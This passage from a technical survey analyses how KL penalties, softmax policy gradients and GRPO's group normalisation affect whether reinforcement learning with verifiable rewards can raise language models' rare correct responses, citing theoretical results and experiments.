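*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) instead compares which problems each model leaves unsolved after k attempts. The method relies on the observation that further samples rarely solve new problems once k is large enough, but whether this happens depends on the task. On the dice puzzles in Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 48% of questions with 1,024 samples, 86% with 4,096 and all of them with 8,192. Someone who stopped at 1,024 samples would have concluded that about half of these questions were outside the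 model's support.

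## What a KL penalty allows and forbids

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the base model, which gives a second argument for support preservation, separate from the argument about sampling. The penalty rules out responses to which the base model assigns a probability of exactly zero. It only discourages responses that are merely rare, and with the coefficients that developers often use, it does so weakly.

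### The best policy under the penalty

With the base model q as the reference policy, penalized training on one prompt maximizes

J(π) = E[ R(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ q), with y sampled from π

where R(y) is the reward. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y) / (q(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ) ]

The expression q(y) exp(R(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into one:

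π\*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this proof and notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is hard to compute.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. A response with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability whatever the evidence, but strong evidence can turn a very small prior into a large posterior. With rewards of 0 and 1, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor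 is about 22,000, so odds of 1 to 9,999 in the running example become 2.2 to 1, and the probability of a correct response rises from 0.0001 to 0.69.

| β | Optimum if c = 0.01 | Optimum if c = 0.0001 | Optimum if c = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% | 0.00027% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The same β therefore has very different effects on easy and hard prompts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% requires a β of 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time, 0.23 if it succeeds a tenth of the time, and 0.088 in the running example. A training run normally uses one β for all its prompts, so the target success rate differs from prompt to prompt.

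With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, the factor is exp(1,000), or about 10⁴³⁴. The ideal policy would then answer correctly more than half the time on any prompt where the reference model gives correct answers a total probability above 10⁻⁴³⁴.

The ideal policy π\* is a reweighted base model, so rejection sampling can reproduce it without any training. The sampler draws responses from the base model, keeps every correct one, and keeps each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). The kept responses follow π\* exactly. In the running example with β = 0.1, this takes about 6,900 draws per kept response, and an ideally trained policy would save that computation.

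### The price of a rare response

If a policy gives positive probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference, the log ratio for that response is infinite, and so is the divergence. Wu and colleagues make this point in a footnote to the first version of their paper and add that the KL penalty enforces support preservation. Unlike their theorem, this argument doesn't depend on how training samples responses or updates the policy, because every policy with a finite penalty stays within the reference's support. But it only rules out responses to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero, and an unmasked softmax never does that.

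Moving probability onto a response adds only a finite KL divergence if the reference model gives that response positive probability. Suppose the reference model gives the correct responses a total probability of c, and a policy moves all its probability onto them while keeping their relative proportions. Each correct response becomes 1/c times as likely, so the log ratio is ln(1/c) for each of them, and the KL divergence is also ln(1/c). That is 9.2 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) for c = 0.0001 and 13.8 nats for c = 0.000001, and each further tenfold decrease in c adds 2.3 nats.

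Multiplying the KL divergence by β converts it from nats into units of reward. In the running example, moving all the probability to correct answers incurs a penalty of 9.2 at β = 1 and raises the reward by at most 1, so the best policy stays very close to the reference policy. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.92, slightly less than the gain, but a policy that gives correct answers a total probability of 0.69 is better still.

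Dymetman gives the price of a partial move. Raising the correct mass from c to μ costs at least

μ ln(μ/c) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − c))

In the running example, raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.036 nats, and raising it to 50% requires 3.9 nats in total. The first hundredfold increase therefore adds about a hundredth as much KL divergence as the next fiftyfold increase.

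Concentrating all the probability on one response y produces a much larger KL divergence, ln(1/q(y)). The typical 10,000-token response in the previous section had a probability of about 10⁻¹³³⁵, so making it certain would produce a divergence of about 3,070 nats. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty would be about 3.1 units of reward, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the base model already solves the question half the time, spreading the probability over all correct responses produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats. As long as the penalty is exact, memorizing a single long solution therefore lowers the objective even when β is tiny.

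### A bound that is too loose to constrain training

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues tried to turn the penalty into a limit on rare responses. Suppose the current policy is within δ nats of the base model, and the base model gives a response y a probability of at most τ. After one more reweighting step, in the notation used here and without added exploration, their bound is

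π′(y) ≤ exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ))

They concluded that the probability of such responses stays negligible.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the sum of absolute differences between two distributions to √(2 KL). For τ = 0.0001 and a budget of 0.1 nats, this limits the response's probability before the reweighting step to about 0.45. Other responses must lose whatever probability one response gains, so a single gain can be at most half the sum of the differences, which lowers the limit to 0.22. Pinsker's inequality also does not account for how improbable the response was to begin with. Dymetman's formula for the KL divergence of a partial move includes this and lowers the limit to about 0.023, roughly a twentieth of the original figure.

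The factor exp(1/β) loosens the bound further. At β = 1 it raises the bound from 0.45 to 1.2, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.1 the bound is above 2 even if the current policy is identical to the base model. Wu and colleagues assumed that training typically uses a strong penalty. Their coefficient is the inverse of β, so a strong penalty corresponds to a small coefficient. DeepSeek-R1's setting corresponds to a coefficient of 1,000, which is a weak penalty.

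Even the tighter limit of 0.023 allows a lot of learning. If the correct mass in the running example rose to 0.023, about 31% of groups would contain a success, up from 0.16%. Training also averages the penalty over prompts. If the policy moved all its probability onto correct responses for one prompt in a hundred, at 9.2 nats each, and didn't change on the others, the average would be 0.092 nats, within the same budget.

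### pass@k and entropy under ideal reweighting

The later version of the paper, which dropped the support theorem, drops this bound too. Wu and colleagues now prove that the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor:

exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β))

This factor is never below one. In the running example with β = 0.1, it is about 6,900. The correct mass therefore cannot fall, and expected pass@k cannot fall for any k. At any cutoff, every question that was accessible before the update remains accessible after it, and more may become accessible. The result assumes a fixed reference, rewards of 0 and 1, direct sampling without truncation, and a policy that can adjust each question independently.

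The factor also cannot exceed 1/c, which limits how much a rare method can gain on easy questions. If the base model solves a question half the time and uses a particular correct method in 1% of its responses, ideal reweighting can raise that method's share to 2% at most. A rare correct response can gain far more on questions that the base model almost never solves. When c = 0.0001, ideal reweighting can make a correct response up to 10,000 times as likely.

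The new version also contradicts an entropy theorem in the first. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and the first version claimed that training with verifiable rewards can never increase it. The proof used the identity

H(π) = H(q) − KL(π ‖ q)

where H is the entropy. The identity holds if q is uniform, but not in general. Wu and colleagues now give a counterexample with one wrong and one correct response. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and a β of about 0.46 changes both to 0.5. Entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, whereas the identity would make it negative, which is impossible. If the same update starts from 0.5 and 0.5, the correct response ends at 0.9 and entropy falls. Whether entropy rises or falls therefore depends on the starting point.

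The proof in the first version also included the claim that reweighting could reduce the total probability of correct responses, which the common factor rules out. But Wu and colleagues themselves report that trained models fail some questions their base models can solve. When rewards are 0 and 1, these failures cannot come from the ideal optimum, so they must come from how training approaches it or fails to reach it.

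A real policy may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model puts about 35% of its probability on correct sequences. The trained policy generates the third token based only on the second, so it can't reliably match the first. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. Almost every sample is then correct, so pass@k is close to 1. But the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token have almost disappeared, although they account for about half of the base model's probability on correct sequences.

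In the same experiment, a policy that can represent the optimum still collapses when β is small and training starts at the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can fail in a related way even with exact gradients. Resetting the reference policy can relieve this problem.

### Whether the objective itself causes mode collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, place the blame on the objective. Mode collapse means that a model ends up producing only a few kinds of output. Their argument starts from the ratio of two responses under the optimum:

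π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = ( q(y₁) / q(y₂) ) · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

If two responses have different rewards, a small β turns even a slight difference into an overwhelming preference. With β = 0.001 and a reward difference of 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of about 10⁴³. A small bonus for formatting could therefore eliminate correct responses that lack the formatting. The question would still count as solved, because other correct responses remain.

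If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model for any β. A correct response that starts out 10,000 times rarer than another stays 10,000 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so they would count this outcome as collapse even though training has made both responses more likely. Their argument explains why penalized training doesn't even out the base model's probabilities for equally rewarded responses, but not why pass@k would fall below the base model's when rewards are 0 and 1. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), nevertheless attributes diversity collapse to the objective regardless of the algorithm.

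GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. In each batch, the anchor z is the good response with the highest probability under the reference model q. Every other good response y gets the anchor's reward plus β · log(q(z)/q(y)). This bonus exactly cancels the effect of the reference probabilities, so the optimum gives all good responses the same probability. At β = 0.1, a response 10,000 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.92. They report that the change improves diversity and quality in language models and in models that generate molecules. A response still has to appear in a rollout to get the bonus.

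*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward. In this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. But when rewards are 0 or 1, every policy that always answers correctly has the same expected reward, so expected reward can explain a collapse only in combination with the path that training takes.

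### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty discussed so far, KL(π ‖ q), is the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the trained policy's responses and is infinite if that policy can produce a response to which the reference policy gives probability zero. The forward divergence, KL(q ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses and is infinite if the trained policy gives probability zero to a response that the reference can produce.

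With a forward penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is

π(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal correct mass is about 0.90, whether c is 0.0001 or 0.000001. At β = 1 it is the square root of c, so the running example reaches 0.01, compared with 0.00027 under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty charges for taking probability away from responses that the reference favours. It hardly matters how rare the responses that gain it were.

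GX-Chen and colleagues also note that the optimum under a forward KL penalty can give probability to high-reward responses that have probability zero under the reference. The argument from infinite divergence therefore applies only to the reverse penalty. However, a forward penalty does not help training find such responses, and its optimum preserves the base model's proportions among correct responses with equal rewards and positive reference probability.

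"Forward" and "reverse" also describe the divergence between the policy and the target π\*, which is a separate choice from the direction of the penalty. Reinforcement learning with a reverse penalty minimizes the reverse divergence from π\*, as the derivation of the optimum shows. Lambert contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes a forward divergence from the distribution of its examples. A sufficiently flexible policy can reach the same target in either direction. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the difference usually described, in which reverse KL concentrates on a few modes and forward KL covers them all, appears when the policy can't match the target.

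Language models generally can't match the target exactly, so the direction of the KL divergence may matter in practice. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains models towards the base model restricted to correct responses, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Reverse KL itself can't be used with this target, because every softmax policy gives some probability to wrong responses, which makes the divergence infinite. Dymetman, a co-author, reports that settings closer to forward KL gave more diverse solutions.

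*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that by focusing on reverse KL, the field has overlooked other divergences that could prevent losses in pass@k. Dymetman reports that forward KL and a symmetric alternative improved both pass@1 and pass@k in that paper. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The suggested reason is that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. These results may be compatible, since a penalty can preserve many solutions and still make the model less accurate on a single attempt.

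### How training estimates the penalty

Nobody can compute the divergence over all possible responses, so training estimates it from the tokens in its rollouts. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. With ρ for a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy, they are

K1 = −log ρ
K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

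Both estimators are correct on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But training needs the gradient of the penalty, and whether that gradient is correct depends on whether the estimate is subtracted from the reward or added directly to the loss that the optimizer minimizes. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using five fresh rollouts per prompt.

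| Estimate | Where it enters | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No, the average is zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss only adds noise to the gradient, because its contribution averages to zero for the same reason a baseline's does. Configurations with the correct gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

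GRPO puts the K3 estimator in the loss. At each position, its average gradient weights every sampled token by ρ, the reference probability divided by the policy probability. The policy probability cancels, leaving an average over the reference's tokens, which is the gradient of the forward KL at that position. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore remark that GRPO may have ended up estimating forward KL by accident. The closed-form optimum for the reverse KL penalty describes the objective GRPO was meant to optimize, but only approximates the one it does optimize.

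GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one success in 16, this makes the reward difference about four times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the effective β is about a quarter of its stated value.

An estimate from sampled tokens is least reliable for responses that training has made rare. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1, and training has lowered the policy's probability to 0.0001. The token then has a weight of 1,000 in GRPO's gradient, but the policy samples it only about once in 10,000 visits to that position. Most updates therefore contain no direct signal to restore the token, and an occasional update contains a very large one. Including K1 in the reward can restore the token indirectly, by lowering the probability of tokens that have become too common.

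Reusing rollouts from an older policy adds another error, and Shah and colleagues find that none of the four configurations then has the correct gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weights that each form of the penalty needs in this case.

### Training without a penalty

According to Dymetman, developers who omit the penalty consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues described training without a penalty as the limit in which β goes to zero and the optimum becomes the base model restricted to correct responses. But setting β to zero is different from approaching it, because any positive β, however small, still breaks ties between policies that are always correct. When β is exactly zero, a policy that repeats one correct response scores as well as one that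 keeps all of them.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is suitable for language models only with the penalty. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, and they cite studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which maximizing reward made text less fluent or less varied. They also point to methods that work about as well by minimizing a divergence from a target, but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence in earlier experiments.

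*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian equivalence but argues that the explicit penalty probably matters little in practice. Stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence often has about the same effect. With an explicit penalty, a policy could score higher on an imperfect reward model at the same divergence, but it did no better on the true objective.

*Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, notes that the equivalence with reverse KL holds only when the penalty is on, but that training on the model's own samples favours solutions close to the starting policy even without it. This tendency comes from the updates, and we can't determine its strength from the closed-form optimum.

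## Why softmax updates are slow for improbable responses

Under a softmax, the gradient that would raise a response's probability is proportional to that probability. Training can therefore take a very long time to make an improbable response likely, even when the closed-form optimum favours it.

### One logit per response

The simplest model, which researchers call tabular, gives every response y to a prompt its own logit θ(y), and each logit can change without affecting the others. Training maximizes the expected reward J, here without a KL penalty. Raising θ(y) slightly increases the probability of y at a rate of π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of any other response u at a rate of π(y)π(u). Multiplying each change by the response's reward and adding them up gives

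∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) (r(y) − J)

A response with an above-average reward therefore gains, but its logit rises slowly if the response is rare.

Suppose exactly one response is correct, with reward 1 and probability p, and all others have reward 0. Then J = p, and the correct logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p). Converting a change in the logit into a change in probability brings in the same factor again. If no single wrong response is likely, the result is

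dp/dt ≈ p²(1 − p)²

One unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or ten steps at 0.1. For small p, the time to reach a probability of one half is close to 1/p. In the running example, with a single correct response, this is about 10,000 units, and the first doubling, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, takes half of that time. If one wrong response has nearly all the remaining probability, p rises about twice as fast.

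Supervised training on a demonstration of the same response maximizes log p instead of p. The gradient on the correct logit is then 1 − p, which is largest when the response is rare, and dp/dt ≈ p(1 − p)².

| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5, expected reward | Time to reach 0.5, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

Each tenfold decrease in the starting probability makes reinforcement learning about ten times slower, but adds only 2.3 units of time to supervised training. This comparison leaves out the work of obtaining the demonstration.

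The tabular model can't be taken literally for long responses. Under this model, a typical response with a probability of 10⁻¹³³⁵ would take about 10¹³³⁵ units to learn, yet language models learn to solve problems that need such responses. In a real network, reinforcing one solution also changes the probabilities of similar ones. The tabular model is more useful for a single choice among a few options, such as the choice of a token that begins a particular method.

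### What sampling changes

With one rollout and no baseline, the sampled update to the correct response's logit is 1 − p if the rollout is correct and zero otherwise. At p = 0.0001, the update is close to 1 in an average of one rollout out of 10,000 and zero in the rest. Its average equals the exact gradient, but its standard deviation is about 100 times that average.

A successful rollout thus has the same effect as a supervised step on that response, so the slowness comes entirely from waiting for successes. At a learning rate of 1, ten successes raise p from 0.0001 to just above one half. The first takes 10,000 rollouts on average and the second about 3,700, because the first success makes the response 2.7 times as likely. All ten take about 15,800, so the total waiting time still scales as 1/p.

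GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but with groups of 16 and a very small p, this makes the average update only about 3.9 times as large. If groups were big enough to measure the standard deviation accurately, the escape time would fall from 10,000 units to about 200, but at p = 0.0001 this would take tens of thousands of rollouts per group. In smaller groups, nearly every advantage is zero.

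Another method, the natural policy gradient, rescales the update to account for how strongly each logit affects the distribution. This removes the factor π(y), and with exact gradients the escape from p = 0.0001 takes only about nine units. With sampling, however, the method doesn't shorten the wait for the first success. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* that the sampled version divides each reward by the probability of the sampled response, so a rare success produces a very large and noisy step. In the running example, one success in a batch of 16 would raise the correct logit by 625 times the learning rate.

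### The pull of responses that are already likely

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves bounds on how fast a tabular softmax policy approaches the best policy when gradients are exact and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After t steps, the shortfall in expected reward is at most C/(p_min² t), where C is a constant and p_min is the best action's lowest probability during training. The paper also proves that the shortfall eventually can't shrink faster than 1/t.

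The upper bound is very loose for rare responses. In the running example, p_min is 0.0001, so the bound is useless until about 100 million steps have passed. At the paper's learning rate of 0.4, the escape actually takes about 25,000 steps.

The best action can also become less likely before it becomes more likely. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, training takes more than 7,000 steps. The second action is then five times as likely as the best one and has almost as high a reward, so its logit initially rises more than four times as fast. Once the second action dominates, J is close to 0.9 and the best action's advantage is only about 0.1.

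In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei and colleagues study this effect directly, again with exact gradients. When they lowered the best action's starting probability, the escape time grew in inverse proportion. They also prove that, for any learning rate up to 1, there are starting policies from which the escape takes at least

C / (Δ · π(a\*))

steps, where C is a constant, π(a\*) is the best action's starting probability and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Larger learning rates and normalized gradients did not solve the problem in their tests. Replacing the softmax with another function, which makes probabilities proportional to a power of each parameter's absolute value, weakened or removed the dependence on the starting probability. The slowdown is therefore a property of the softmax.

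With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong response can't gain probability in this way, because its reward is never above the average. The examples require a response that gets partial credit, such as a wrong answer that earns some reward for its formatting.

These results concern a single choice, whereas a language model makes a sequence of choices. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, describes multi-step problems in which softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or longer, even with exact gradients. Theorists constructed these problems as worst cases, but Huang and colleagues also prove an exponential slowdown for a single choice, starting from a base model that often gives the best response.

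### Committing to one response under sampling

Sampling adds the risk that the actions that happen to be drawn early in training determine the final policy. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) analyses a tabular policy that samples one action at a time and receives a positive reward without noise. Under these assumptions, ordinary softmax policy gradient still converges to the best action in probability. The natural gradient is much faster with exact gradients, but with sampling it can settle permanently on any action, including the worst.

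When an algorithm keeps sampling the same action, ordinary softmax policy gradient shrinks the total probability of all other actions roughly as 1/t, while natural policy gradient shrinks it exponentially. If the chance of sampling another action is 1/t at step t, the chance of never doing so between steps 2 and n is 1/n. This tends to zero, so the algorithm eventually samples another action. If the chance instead starts at 1/2 and halves at every step, the algorithm has a 29% chance of never sampling another action. Mei and colleagues prove that, without outside information about which action is best, this trade-off between converging quickly and being certain to reach the best action applies to a broad class of algorithms.

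The assumption of positive rewards matters for RLVR. If a wrong response has a reward of 0 and there is no baseline, sampling it doesn't change the policy, so the policy can't commit to it. The policy can still commit to one correct response at the expense of others. The proof of failure doesn't directly apply to PPO. Although PPO is often described as a form of natural gradient, its first update on fresh rollouts doesn't divide the reward by the response's probability.

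Later work proves that ordinary softmax policy gradient converges under weaker assumptions. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence with noisy rewards for any constant learning rate, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to policies whose logits are linear functions of fixed features, under conditions on those features. However, a guarantee of eventual convergence is weak if convergence takes time of order 1/p.

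Bounds on regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, are more informative about finite training. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves a bound that grows slowly with the number of steps. The bound holds only for learning rates that shrink with the square of the smallest reward gap, a requirement Lattimore calls disappointing. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) reports that earlier work showed regret can grow faster than logarithmically when the learning rate exceeds the reward gap.

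### Vanishing gradients in language models

The first systematic study of this problem in language models came from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They prove that the exact gradient for a prompt is at most

6 L γ · STD^(2/3)

where L is the response length, γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The bound applies to any model with a softmax output, whatever its average reward. If all responses to a prompt score about the same, the gradient is small, even if that score is poor. In the tabular case above, the gradient on the correct logit is p(1 − p), which is the variance of the reward, so it shrinks much faster than the general bound requires.

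Razin and colleagues looked for prompts whose reward barely varies across a model's responses. They tested two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, and estimated the standard deviation of each prompt's reward from ten responses. Three datasets contained many prompts with a low reward and almost no variation, often because the model continued the input text instead of doing the task. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training.

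The correlation could also have come from poor sampling. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks small enough to compute exact gradients. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several arbitrary labels per example. They then rewarded a label that, for some examples, was not one of these. Reinforcement learning made little progress on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training fit them quickly. For linear models, they prove that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/STD², compared with ln(1/STD) for supervised training. With a single correct response, these correspond to the 1/p and ln(1/p) of the tabular model.

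On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101, and none of the higher learning rates, temperatures or entropy bonuses tested raised it. Adding a supervised phase beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, was enough to reach 96% of that reward. The optimizer was Adam, which doesn't help a prompt with a small gradient because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with larger gradients still dominate that batch.

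These experiments predate RLVR, and their models often failed to attempt the task. Current base models usually attempt it, but on hard problems they can still fail in almost every rollout, so the reward has almost no variance. GRPO's rescaling, which Razin and colleagues' PPO runs lacked, addresses part of the problem but has no effect on groups where every rollout fails.

### Whether rare correct responses rise later

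Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that the slow growth of rare responses explains why some studies find that training narrows a model's abilities while others find that it extends them. In their account, training begins with an exploitation stage that mostly samples and reinforces responses that are already likely. A rare but better response stays rare or becomes rarer. Once the likely response is nearly certain, its logit stops growing. An exploration stage can then follow, in which training occasionally samples the better response and raises its probability at the expense of the likely one. Training would therefore narrow the model's abilities if stopped early, but could extend them if continued.

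A simulation with three actions illustrates this explanation. One action is likely and has a positive reward, another is rare and has a higher reward, and the third has a reward of 0. Each step samples two actions, subtracts their mean reward from each reward to get the advantages, and updates the logits with a learning rate of 0.1. The probability of the likely action rises first, but the action with the higher reward later replaces it.

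The result depends on the difference in reward. If a group contains both the likely action and a better one, the better action gets a positive advantage and the likely action gets a negative one. But with a 0-or-1 verifier, two correct responses both get an advantage of zero, so the rare one can't displace the common one. Yao and colleagues reply in a footnote that probability ratios create differences between positive rewards. But on fresh rollouts every ratio is 1, and the differences that arise later don't depend on which response is better.

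Under the exact gradient, the gap between the logits of two correct responses with equal rewards changes at a rate of (1 − J)(π₁ − π₂), so it always widens in favor of the more likely response. For example, if two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, and one wrong response has the remaining 0.89, the rarer correct response rises to 0.018 as training raises the total correct probability to about 0.6. It then falls back to about 0.01 when the total reaches 0.93, and to 0.001 when the total reaches 0.999. The rare correct response therefore gains probability early and loses it later, which is the reverse of the two-stage account.

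The account is more plausible for single tokens. If a common opening token leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and a rare opening token does so 90% of the time, the rare one has a higher expected reward even with a 0-or-1 verifier. Training can therefore favour it later, as in the simulation. The wait still grows as 1/p, and the rare token may lose its advantage if training makes the common one more reliable in the meantime.

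Experiments with language models don't settle the matter. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 72.6% on the benchmark MATH-500, rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024 (a gain of two problems out of 30), and stayed at 46.7% on AIME 2025. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@256 fell on all three competition benchmarks they tested. These figures compare base models with trained ones, so they can't show a loss followed by a recovery.

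Yao and colleagues also tried updating only on rollouts with negative advantages. This moves probability from failed responses to all others in proportion to their current probabilities. For the Qwen model, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 to 66.7%, but the result on MATH-500 was 72.2%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

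## Prompts on which every sampled response fails

If a model almost never solves a prompt, nearly every group of rollouts for that prompt is an all-fail group, in which no rollout passes the verifier. GRPO's reward gradient is exactly zero for such a group, whereas the gradients described in the previous section are only small on average for improbable responses.

### Why equal rewards give no gradient

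If all G rollouts in a group have the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean and the standard deviation is zero, so every advantage is 0/0. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, avoid this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, while *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) sets the advantages to zero directly. Both methods give Aᵢ = 0 for every rollout.

For fresh rollouts, the reward part of the gradient is a weighted sum of the terms

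Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

so it is zero whatever the rollouts contain. Clipping makes no difference, since it only changes a factor that multiplies the advantage.

When every sampled response to a prompt fails, a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy back towards the reference. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that this can lead to drift or even unlearning on hard prompts. The pull is absent at the first training step, because the policy and the reference are identical. Without a penalty, an all-fail group contributes nothing to the update, although updates on other prompts can still change the model's responses to the failed prompt.

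Plain REINFORCE, like GRPO, leaves the model unchanged when every rollout fails. When every rollout is correct, REINFORCE raises the probability of all of them, while GRPO again makes no update.

PPO uses a learned baseline, so failures can have a negative advantage even when every sampled response fails. If the value network predicts a reward of 0.1, each failure has an advantage of about −0.1 and the update makes it less likely. In the running example, an accurate prediction would be 0.0001, so each failure would have an advantage of only about −0.0001. On very hard prompts, PPO therefore makes failures noticeably less likely only if the value network overestimates the model's success rate.

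For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula that covers every kind of group. The update is the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by

√(m(G − m)) / G

where m is the number of successes. With G = 16, this factor is 0 for no successes, 0.24 for one, and 0.5, its maximum, for eight. A single success thus takes the update from nothing to almost half its greatest weight.

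### How often all 16 rollouts fail

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The table shows this probability for G = 16, along with the average number of visits to the prompt until a group contains a success, assuming p stays constant.

| Success probability p | Chance that all 16 rollouts fail | Average visits until the first success |
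|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 85% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 625 |

Few training runs visit a prompt 625 times. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) reports results for the first 1,000 steps of each training run, with 32 prompts per step from a collection of 103,000 problems, so the average problem comes up only about 0.3 times in those steps. A model can still learn from some very hard prompts if there are many of them. Out of 5,000 prompts with p = 0.0001, each visited once, a random set of about eight would produce a success.

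All-correct groups have probability pᴳ, so a prompt with p = 0.9 has an 18.5% chance of producing one. They also have no reward gradient, but the model already solves these prompts and has nothing left to discover. The chance that a group has equal rewards of either kind is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

which is the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. A count of equal-reward groups therefore can't distinguish a model that is stuck from one that has mastered its training data.

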